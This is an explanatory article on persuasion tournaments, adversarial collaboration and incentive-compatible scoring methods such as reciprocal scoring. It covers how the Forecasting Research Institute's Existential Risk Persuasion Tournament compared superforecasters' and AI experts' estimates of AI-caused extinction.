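# Persuasion tournaments and adversarial collaboration between forecasters and AI experts

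## What are persuasion tournaments and adversarial collaborations, and why use them for AI risk?

A persuasion tournament is a contest in which people forecast events, exchange arguments with others who disagree, and then forecast again. Organizers reward participants for accuracy and for persuading others. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together and agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's minds. Both methods grew out of psychology, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has contributed to both.

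The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is a researcher, has used both methods to study whether AI could wipe out humanity. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and an adversarial collaboration with 22 participants followed in April and May 2023. The XPT brought together superforecasters, generalists who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and domain experts, recruited for their knowledge of a field such as AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons. The two groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 differed about eightfold, and four months of discussion did not close the gap.

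### What the superforecasters' record covers

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same questions and are ranked by how close they came once the answers are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Some papers, including *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), double these numbers so that the scale runs from 0 to 2.

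The name "superforecasters" comes from a series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored for four years from 2011. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. At the end of each season, the project picked its most accurate forecasters, roughly the top 2%, and grouped them into teams for the next season. In a master class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock described the habit of distinguishing fine degrees of uncertainty, such as moving a candidate's chances from 60% to 58%, then 57%, then 63% as events unfold.

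The project won. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, reports that the project's average Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. This account comes from the project's own leaders, and some psychologists have questioned how much of the advantage was skill. Hauenstein and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2024 and pointed out that participants chose which questions to answer and when. Forecasters who pick easy questions, or wait until the answer is nearly clear, will look more accurate than those who do neither. In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers took up this criticism as a subject for joint work with the critics.

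For AI risk, the more serious limit is the kind of question IARPA asked. It wanted questions that would resolve soon and that its question writers thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of coming true, such as whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013 or how far German and Spanish bond yields would diverge. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the organizers left out questions on which virtually everyone would be right, such as whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow. Whether humans will go extinct within a few years is a similar question. Brier scores are also less useful for such questions. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and it does not happen, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, but a single such question is very weak evidence of who had the better estimate.

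The time horizon is short too. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of FRI's 2023 study, that most evidence on this kind of forecasting concerns geopolitical events zero to two years away. In a later comparison by Good Judgment Inc., the commercial successor to the project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Nobody has scored forecasts that reach to 2100, but there is a little evidence from beyond two years. Tetlock and others found that on some types of question experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates even over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two.

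In 2022, the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb and his co-authors criticized superforecasting's treatment of rare events, calling it a "masquerade" that claimed to measure extreme risks with sports-like contests. Tetlock and colleagues answered that measuring extreme risks was never the goal. But they conceded that nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters work on such risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events become rarer. Neither side knows how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

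### How adversarial collaboration works

Taleb and Tetlock tried to work through their differences in a joint paper in 2013 but never finished it. Karger and colleagues attribute this partly to Tetlock's refusal to accept that making institutions robust to shocks could replace estimating probabilities, since robustness costs money and someone has to decide which shocks to prepare for first.

The term "adversarial collaboration" comes from Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics. *Adversarial Collaboration*, his lecture for Edge, traces the idea to experiments he ran about forty years earlier with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. Kahneman would design a study, get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and run it. The result matched his prediction,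 but within minutes she found a way to reconcile it with her view. When she tested his theory, he did the same. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before a study, a person reasons forward from a theory and cannot see how it would produce the unwelcome result. Once they know the result, they can much more easily work backward to a slightly amended theory that explains it.

Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" after a later and friendlier dispute with Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec over whether people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had run a similar exercise in 1988, with Edwin Locke as the neutral party, but Kahneman did not know of it. The rules took shape in a harder case, which *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes in detail.

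The dispute concerned a puzzle about Linda, a fictional woman whose description makes her sound like a feminist. People tend to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be right. Ralph Hertwig suspected that in some versions readers took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean both groups added together. He proposed a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and expected it to eliminate the error. Kahneman expected the error to remain. Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data.

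In the first experiment, with about 108 students in each group, one group estimated that 24.6 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, while another estimated that 40.2 fit Hertwig's wording. That result favored Kahneman. Hertwig then asked to remove an unrelated occupation that students had also been rating, and with about 96 students per group the averages were 21.4 and 21.8, which showed no error. Kahneman asked for several unrelated items and a ranking step, and with about 40 students per group the error returned, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8. Each man kept his own interpretation, but they now had a fairly exact idea of when the error appears, which neither had at the start.

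Mellers and colleagues turned the experience into a protocol. Before the study, the participants name results that would change their minds at least somewhat and say how they would interpret unexpected results. The arbiter writes this down, because people later misremember what they promised. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose another. The arbiter controls the data. They publish together, but if one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.

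Tetlock and the psychologist Cory Clark now run the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania to help scientists with competing views design studies together. Rosenberg and colleagues, who followed the same tradition, describe two steps. Each side first shows that it can state the other's position fairly. Then, before seeing any data, the sides agree on what evidence would move each toward the other. The practice is still rare. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) found much enthusiasm for the idea but few scholars who had tried it.

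Kahneman said he did not expect the method to change many minds. He valued it because researchers tend to choose experiments that favor their own theories, and an opponent will push for experiments that do not. Mellers and colleagues likewise judged success by surprising results and new testable hypotheses, and did not require agreement. By that standard, a study of AI risk in which nobody changes their mind could still succeed if it found where the two sides disagree and what evidence would favor one side over the other.

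### Why bring the two groups together on AI

AI researchers know the technology, but few have a scored forecasting record. Superforecasters have such records, but for other subjects and much shorter periods. In a post on the XPT written jointly with FRI, Hadshar says there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical fields like AI, to long horizons or to events outside past experience. Hadshar also suggests that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. So when the two groups disagree, it isn't clear which to trust.

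Before the XPT began, Karger and colleagues expected generalists to forecast more accurately. They expected specialists to be better at finding early warning signs, but also more prone to false alarms that fit their theories. They gave even odds that mixed teams would do better than either group alone. In a partial test of the first expectation, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

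An ordinary survey could have recorded the disagreement, but it would have collected one number from each person, usually with no reward for careful answers, and left the reader to guess at the reasons. In the XPT, participants wrote out their reasoning and worked in teams through four stages. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that policymakers find it hard to act on a "black box number" from a crowd and much easier to act on an analyst's account of what drives a risk. Written reasons also let opponents identify the step they dispute.

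A tournament also measures what people believe before and after they hear the other side's arguments. If the gap between the two sides closes, they probably disagreed partly because they didn't know those arguments, and if it stays, that explanation becomes less likely. Events during the tournament can also change people's beliefs, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In the 2023 study, six of the eleven participants who were most worried about AI lowered their forecasts, and three of those six gave the policy response to AI that spring as their reason. A comparison group that followed the same news but skipped the discussions would have helped to separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news.

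Persuasion by itself is no sign of truth, since a fluent team can talk others into a worse forecast. Karger and colleagues therefore proposed to score an explanation by how much it improves its readers' accuracy. If a reader's forecast is *p*, the explanation shifts it by Δ, and the outcome is *y* (1 or 0), the explanation earns

(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + Δ − *y*)²

averaged over everyone who reads it. Suppose a reader goes from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, the explanation earns 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24, and if it does not, the explanation loses 0.16. The formula needs a known outcome, which a question about 2100 will not supply in time. For such questions the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

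### What the forecasts are about

FRI's two studies asked about different outcomes, and the names sound alike.

| Term | Study | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | XPT, 2022 | More than 10% of humans die within five years |
| Extinction | XPT, 2022 | Humanity dies out, or the population falls below 5,000 |
| Existential catastrophe | Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Humanity dies out; or world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) for at least a million years, starting before 2100; or the population stays below 1 million for at least a million years, starting before 2100 |

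A disaster that left 4,000 survivors whose descendants repopulated the planet would count as extinction in the XPT but not as an existential catastrophe in the 2023 study. A population of 500,000 that never recovered would count as an existential catastrophe in the 2023 study but not as extinction in the XPT. Neither definition would cover AI systems taking control of the world and keeping a few million humans alive in a growing economy, though people who worry about AI often have something like that in mind. One participant in the 2023 study lowered a forecast because they had come to think a takeover without existential catastrophe was more likely.

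The choice of outcome also changes how large the disagreement looks. For AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, the XPT medians were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters, a ratio of nearly six. For extinction they were 3% and 0.38%, a ratio of about eight but a much smaller gap in percentage points. For the 2023 study, FRI chose eleven "concerned" participants and eleven "skeptics" for their strong disagreement. Their final medians for existential catastrophe were 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of roughly 170. Because FRI selected participants this way and changed the question, the higher ratio doesn't show that the dispute had grown since the XPT. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked the same people about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%, which lowered the ratio to 32 but widened the gap to 31 percentage points.

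Estimates of different risks are easy to mix up. In his interview, Karger correctly gives 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters as the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, but later, from memory, he gives the same figures for AI. Estimates from outside FRI need even more care. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 10% in *The Precipice* (2020), but as Hadshar notes, he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a broader outcome than extinction, and his estimate runs to 2120.

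## How can forecasters be rewarded on questions that may never be resolved?

An organizer who pays for accurate forecasts of human extinction by 2100 would have to wait most of a century to reward them, and couldn't reward anyone if extinction occurred. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by paying forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, and on short-run questions it has worked about as well as ordinary scoring. But where two groups openly disagree, as they do about AI, forecasters can earn more by hiding their disagreement than by reporting it.

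### Why ordinary scoring fails

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) compares the problem to asking someone how likely a firm is to go bankrupt next quarter when the firm will pay them at the quarter's end. If the firm goes bankrupt, they get nothing whatever they forecast, so they care about their score only if the firm survives, and in that case the best forecast is 0%.

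The same thing happens with extinction. Suppose an organizer promises to pay $100 × (1 − *p*²) in 2100 for a forecast *p*, which is the Brier score turned into money. A forecaster who really believes the probability is *q* can collect only if humanity survives, so their expected payment is

$100 × (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*²)

This is largest at *p* = 0, whatever *q* is. Someone who thought extinction as likely as not should still write 0%.

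Even with a low chance of payment, honest forecasts would earn the most on average if an organizer checked one forecast in ten, picked at random. Lehmann points out that researchers could use this method to get honest forecasts about whether ten studies will replicate, even if they can afford to repeat only one. The method fails for questions about extinction because the chance of payment depends on the answer.

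Even a forecaster who cared only about being proved right would learn very little from humanity's survival to 2100. The XPT medians of 0.38% and 3% imply that superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and AI experts gave it 97%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. An observer who started with even odds between the two estimates should therefore be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' figure after seeing humanity survive. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the observer would need about 112 independent questions of this kind, all ending in survival.

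Changing the scoring formula helps only a little. In 2022, Karger and colleagues recommended replacing the Brier score with the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. If a rare event occurred, forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would get nearly the same Brier scores, 0.992 and 0.941, although one forecast was eight times the other. Their logarithmic scores would be −5.57 and −3.51, and a forecast of 0% would score minus infinity. Logarithmic scoring is therefore better for rare disasters that leave survivors. But if the event did not occur, the two forecasts would score −0.004 and −0.030, a difference still too small to help the organizer much in telling them apart.

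### How reciprocal scoring works

The idea of rewarding people for matching other people's answers goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 imagined a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game on the same principle, in which two players see the same picture and score if they type the same label. Lehmann uses a picture of a lynx to show that this gives players a reason to share only common knowledge. A player who recognizes it as an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

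*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) applies the same principle to more carefully chosen participants. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that don't communicate. Everyone submits a forecast and receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. Nobody needs to know the outcome, so the organizer can pay within days. If a forecaster thinks the other team is skilled and trying to find the right answer, their best guess about that team's median should also be their best guess about the truth.

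A prize for matching answers can reward forecasters who make little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Once they all agree on any of these numbers, nobody gains by switching, because anyone who switches loses the prize. Each of the three outcomes is therefore an equilibrium, and the organizer cannot tell which one the group has reached.

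To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is that at least one forecaster, Anna, always works hard, and that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does, even if they don't know who. The second is that everyone believes all who work hard will reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, 500 million is the only equilibrium left. For AI risk, the second assumption is much harder to accept than the first, since hard work in the XPT did not lead the two groups to the same answer.

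Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. The true value is θ. A forecaster puts in effort *e*, at a cost *C*(*e*), and gets an estimate θᵢ that is right on average and has a variance of 1/*e*, so that more work means less noise. They then submit a forecast *f*. If *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts, the forecaster's utility is

*U* = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*)

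Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for being close to the others. The model uses the average for convenience, while the experiments used the median so that a few extreme answers would not matter. Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero gives the best forecast:

*f* = (α × best guess of θ + π × best guess of *f̄*) / (α + π)

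The 2021 preprint omits the division by α + π, and Karger and colleagues restored it in 2022. Suppose α is 1 and π is 3. A forecaster who believes the risk is 3% and expects the others to average 0.38% should report (3 + 3 × 0.38)/4, or about 1.04%. Without the division, the formula gives 4.14%, which cannot be right because it is higher than both the forecaster's own estimate and the average they expect from the others.

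This conflict doesn't arise in the model. Everyone's estimate is unbiased, and nobody has reason to think their own is unusual, so each forecaster expects the average to equal their own estimate and reports that estimate honestly. The prize also increases effort. With honest reports, a forecaster's expected loss is (α + π)/*e* plus the cost of the effort. If each unit of effort costs *c*, the best choice is *e* = √((α + π)/*c*), so quadrupling the total stakes doubles the effort.

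This depends on the forecasters' errors being independent and centered on the truth. If everyone relies on the same flawed paper, their forecasts will be close together, and the organizer will pay large rewards even though the median is wrong. Karger and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

### The two experiments

Karger and colleagues ran their first study on June 4 and 5, 2021, with paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each, they gave a middle estimate and four other points describing the range they thought plausible. Of the 1,479 people who finished, the researchers kept 1,284 and excluded 195 for failing checks,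 rushing or giving impossible answers, under rules they had registered in advance.

The researchers randomly assigned these people to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, five people would win $100 by lottery, and the instructions did not mention accuracy as a way to win. The table shows forecasting errors, so lower is better, on a scale where the control group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The control group's median is below 0 because a few very bad forecasters pull its average up.

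| Group | People | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, full range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The reciprocal and Brier groups scored almost identically on the middle estimate (*p* = 0.40), and both beat the control group. When the researchers scored the full range, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (*p* = 0.03). The benefit over the control group is clear only when all ten questions are pooled. The reciprocal group's advantage reached *p* = 0.05 or lower on three of the individual questions.

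This is good evidence that people work harder and forecast better for a prize tied to a panel's opinion than for no accuracy prize at all. It is weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring as Karger and colleagues describe it, in which two matched teams predict each other. Lehmann points out that participants instead predicted a panel of superforecasters, and may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth. The instructions encouraged this by saying that superforecasters are very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Each question also came with a link to past data, so someone guessing the panel's view of next month's oil price could look up the current price and adjust it a little, and the panel would probably do much the same. Past data are a far less useful starting point for forecasting human extinction.

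The second study came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records and asked them how many Americans would die of COVID-19. The teams then answered again for each of thirteen policy options, assuming the government introduced it immediately. Eleven were single policies, such as a federal mask mandate, and two were bundles. The difference between a team's two answers was its estimate of how many lives the policy would save. Nobody can check such an estimate directly, because the country either adopted the policy or it didn't. The forecasters worked alone for four days and then shared their reasoning within their teams for the rest of the two weeks.

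The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected the most from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which the median forecaster thought would prevent about 48,000 deaths that year. The stay-at-home order alone came second, at 27,500, and a $20 billion vaccine prize came last, at zero.

Such agreement does not show that the ranking was right. Karger and colleagues compared it with later research and found mixed support. Studies of European regions also found little benefit from banning only large gatherings, but several studies found weaker effects for stay-at-home orders than the forecasters had expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the ranking with the paper he considered the best on the subject. He thought the order looked roughly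 right, but said he would not be too impressed by a match, since the forecasters might have found the same paper and copied its results.

The baseline forecasts, which assumed no new policy, could be checked against actual deaths, and they were too optimistic. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, and they gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September 2021, nearly 317,000 people had already died that year. Two teams can therefore agree about the effects of policies while both misjudge the epidemic those policies are meant to control. Their ranking of the policies may still hold even if the totals are wrong, but the errors show that a strong record on earlier questions does not guarantee good forecasts in a new situation.

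### What happens when two schools of thought already disagree

Suppose an AI expert believes the risk of extinction is 3%, and the organizer will pay them for being close to the superforecasters' median, which the expert expects to be 0.38%. If the expert cares only about the prize, they should report 0.38%. Readers would then wrongly conclude that the expert agrees with the superforecasters.

If the organizer scored each side against the other, each side's report in the model would be one quarter its own belief and three quarters the other side's report. This assumes that people still care about the prize three times as much as about the truth, and that everyone knows what both sides really believe. Solving the two equations gives 1.88% for the experts and 1.50% for the superforecasters, so the eightfold gap shrinks to a ratio of 1.25 without anyone changing their mind. If people cared only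 about the prize, any number that both sides settled on would be an equilibrium.

Scoring people against their own group's forecasts removes the pressure to conform to the opposing view, but it means that experts who forecast 3% and superforecasters who forecast 0.38% can both collect close to the full prize. The organizer learns what each group believes but gets no help in deciding which group to believe.

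Karger and colleagues knew about this danger, and their preprint proposes using only forecasters with strong track records, since a participant who trusts the other team to be unbiased has no reason to adjust for its bias. In 2022 they added that the teams must not be able to guess each other's leanings. For example, a team that expects China hawks to be obsessed with biological war could copy that view without doing any work. On AI risk the leanings are public, and any future participant can roughly predict each group's answers from the XPT medians.

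The method can also be adapted to known schools of thought. In 2021, Peter Scoblic and colleagues identified four schools of thinking about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what members of each school would say. In a tournament on AI, an organizer could ask participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for their predictions of the expert and superforecaster medians, and pay only for the predictions. Participants would then have no financial reason to distort their own forecasts, or to work hard on them. The score would measure intersubjective accuracy, meaning how well someone predicts other people's forecasts, so a person could score very well and still be badly wrong about AI.

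Karger and colleagues proposed testing how far reciprocal scoring can be trusted over time by asking every long-run question in two forms, one about the event and one about the other team's forecast. Organizers could then check whether the reciprocal forecasts made in one year anticipated events one, two or three years later. Karger and colleagues expected reciprocal scoring to slow the loss of accuracy, because people take more care when they get feedback within days than when they must wait decades for it. To illustrate, they put the share of short-run accuracy left after *t* years at 0.9 to the power √*t* with reciprocal scoring and 0.75 to the power √*t* without it, which gives 59% and 24% at 25 years. They had no data for the 0.9 or the 0.75 and described both as best guesses.

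### Private information, laziness and collusion

A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't faces the same problem as the player who recognized the Iberian lynx. Using the information would move their forecast toward the truth but away from the other team's forecast. To address this, Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each person on a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. So a forecaster who has read the article can expect that someone on the other team has too.

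This works for articles in obscure languages but less well for secrets. If each person has a 1% chance of finding the information, a team of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time. The chances also aren't independent when the information is an unpublished result inside one AI company, where everyone who knows it may have promised not to tell. Even if one person finds it, they still have to persuade enough teammates to move the team's median. Domain experts are in the tournament partly because they know things that others don't, so this weakness affects them most.

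Karger and colleagues suggest discouraging laziness by recruiting people who value their reputation, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions, and having outside judges rate written explanations for creativity, logic and factual accuracy. To prevent friends on opposite teams from colluding by agreeing on a number in advance, they suggest keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring the discussions, and using more than two teams or comparing each person with randomly chosen members of other teams. Alexander doubted that these measures would stop a dedicated cheater, but added that people can in theory cheat in any tournament and most tournaments manage despite this.

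After the COVID-19 study, Karger and colleagues asked the participants anonymously whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they always had. The other seven said they sometimes deviated from them, by about 15% on average. Asked about possible reasons, seven said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Five thought they could spot patterns in how others would answer, four expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked. A 15% adjustment would hardly matter next to an eightfold disagreement, but these forecasters had similar backgrounds and were working on a question without two entrenched camps, so they had little reason to adjust by more.

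### Bets, truth serums and markets

A pessimist can't collect on a bet after extinction, but the optimist can pay first. The pessimist then pays back a larger sum if the world is still here on an agreed date. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, have a bet of this kind.

A bet on extinction in which the optimist pays now and the pessimist repays later if humanity survives is, over long periods, almost entirely a loan. Suppose the pessimist will owe $1,000 in 2100. Ignoring interest, someone who puts extinction at 0.38% should pay up to $996.20 today for that promise, and someone who puts it at 3% should accept anything above $970. They can agree on a price, but a difference of about 0.03 percentage points a year in the interest rates they can get elsewhere, or a modest doubt about whether the pessimist's heirs will pay, would cancel the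 advantage of betting. Even at the 20% and 0.12% medians from FRI's 2023 study, an interest rate difference of about 0.3 points a year would be enough. Bets work better over a few years between people who disagree strongly about those years, but even then they show only that each person liked the odds, not what probability each assigned.

Alexander describes another way to shorten the wait. Traders today could bet on the price of a similar market in five years, traders in that market would bet on the price five years later, and so on until 2100. Traders would get their money back every few years. In his example, whether the United States will have a larger economy than China in 2100, the final market can be settled on the actual result. For extinction, the final market can pay only survivors, so its traders should price extinction near zero. Traders in every earlier market should anticipate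 this and do the same.

The psychologist Drazen Prelec took a different approach in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score has two parts, shown here with equal weight:

score = ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + Σⱼ *x̄ⱼ* × ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*)

*k* is the person's answer, *x̄* is the share of people who gave a particular answer, *y* is the person's prediction of that share, and *ȳ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

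Suppose 100 people say whether the chance of AI-caused extinction is above 1%, and 30 say yes. Those 30 predicted that 35% would say yes, while the other 70 predicted 15%. The geometric means of all 100 predictions are 19.3% for yes and 78.4% for no. Each person who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.193), or 0.44, and each person who said no scores ln(0.70/0.784), or −0.11. Subtracting penalties for inaccurate predictions, 0.01 for yes and 0.07 for no, gives totals of 0.43 and −0.19. The minority scores higher because its view was more common than people had expected, which is no evidence that the view is correct.

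This rule rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so someone who holds a view will usually expect it to be more common than other people predict. Prelec's proof requires that everyone start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, which may not be true of superforecasters and AI experts. The reward for honesty also disappears if, for example, everyone already knows that 30% say yes and predicts exactly that, because both answers then score zero. Researchers have nevertheless used the method widely. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* lists projects on artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts, the last linked to the same IARPA program that produced the superforecasters.

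Karger has since worked on a design that deals more directly with private information. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), participants report one after another, and after each report the market closes with some fixed probability. Nearly everyone's payment then depends on how close they were to the final forecast, measured by a logarithmic rule. If the final forecast is 2%, for example, a forecast of 3% scores −0.100 and a forecast of 0.38% scores −0.115. Because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports, someone who uses their private information can influence the forecast that determines their pay, which gives them a reason to use it. This fixes the lynx problem if later participants recognize good information. If a skeptic and a worried expert read the same reports and draw opposite conclusions, the payments will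 depend heavily on which of them happens to report last.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind and concluded that nobody should rely on them yet in science, policy or business. The theory is often elegant, but there are few experiments. Most of the methods are also so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their pay, which makes the incentives unlikely to change what they do. Reciprocal scoring is simpler than most, and Lehmann calls the results of its two studies very promising. Lehmann also describes a 2025 experiment on low-probability events, in which Pavel Atanasov and colleagues tested a similar method that compares each forecast with a combination of other people's forecasts. This method improved accuracy over unpaid answers by about as much as the Brier score did. Atanasov and colleagues could measure that improvement only on events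 whose outcomes they could check.

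## How was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament run, and what did it find?

Participants in the XPT forecast the risks of extinction and catastrophe, first alone and then with growing exposure to people who disagreed. Before any discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, these figures had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimates. The two groups disagreed much less about how fast AI would advance than about how dangerous it would be.

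### Who took part

In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and Karger applied for a grant to run the tournament. Ord had recently published estimates of existential risk, and some people claimed to have predicted the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls that earlier estimates were scattered and hard to compare. Some authors used "AI risk" to mean human extinction, while others used it for much milder harms. The organizers therefore spent about six months writing definitions, some of them three pages long.

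To find experts, the organizers contacted people in academic labs, companies and think tanks and asked their own professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Research assistants judged which applicants were experts and in which fields. The organizers then chose experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each field, so they took more AI experts than climate experts. The final sample was 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although one of FRI's own posts swaps the two numbers.

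The tournament had few experts in any one field. Karger remembers about ten on nuclear weapons. Fourteen biosecurity experts completed a survey before the tournament, and up to 23 AI experts answered the AI questions in the survey after it. An expert median on a single risk therefore reflects the views of a few dozen people at most.

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who happened to be reachable and willing to spend four months on the project. They were probably younger than most readers would expect, and 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. AI Impacts, a research group that also surveys AI experts, instead starts from a list of people who have published computer science papers. Many don't reply, but readers know which population the answers came from.

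Self-selection could also have made the gap look too small. The most worried experts may have preferred to spend their time reducing the risks, and three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. If many people of both kinds stayed away, the XPT missed some of the highest and lowest forecasts. Karger is less concerned about the missing experts, because those who took part gave estimates similar to those in earlier surveys. But worried people may have been more likely to answer those surveys too.

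### The questions and the four stages

Participants debated 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the XPT forecasts to weigh the benefits of scientific research against its dangers. Everyone forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as spending on AI, and could answer more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the total as 172, probably because it counts each date separately.

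The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams. Members debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts.
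4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own if they learned something new.

Participants made individual forecasts throughout, so nobody had to accept a team's answer. They explained their reasoning at every stage, and each team summarized its members' main arguments. Participants wrote more than five million words in total, and Clancy reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Discussions took place on an online platform, without compulsory video calls or a moderator to help two people find the source of a disagreement.

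The stages were ordered to help show whose arguments changed a forecast. The arguments behind a change in stage 2 probably came from people with a similar background, while a change in stage 3 could come from meeting the other side. But the stages took place weeks apart and the XPT had no comparison group, so part of any change could be a response to the news.

### What participants earned money for

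FRI paid for different things depending on how long it would have to wait for an answer.

| What participants submitted | What earned money |
|---|---|
| Forecasts up to 2030 | Accuracy, with bonuses in 2024 and 2030 |
| Their own forecasts for later dates | Nothing |
| Predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say about later dates | Closeness to those groups' forecasts |
| Comments and written explanations | Teammates' votes for the most useful ones |

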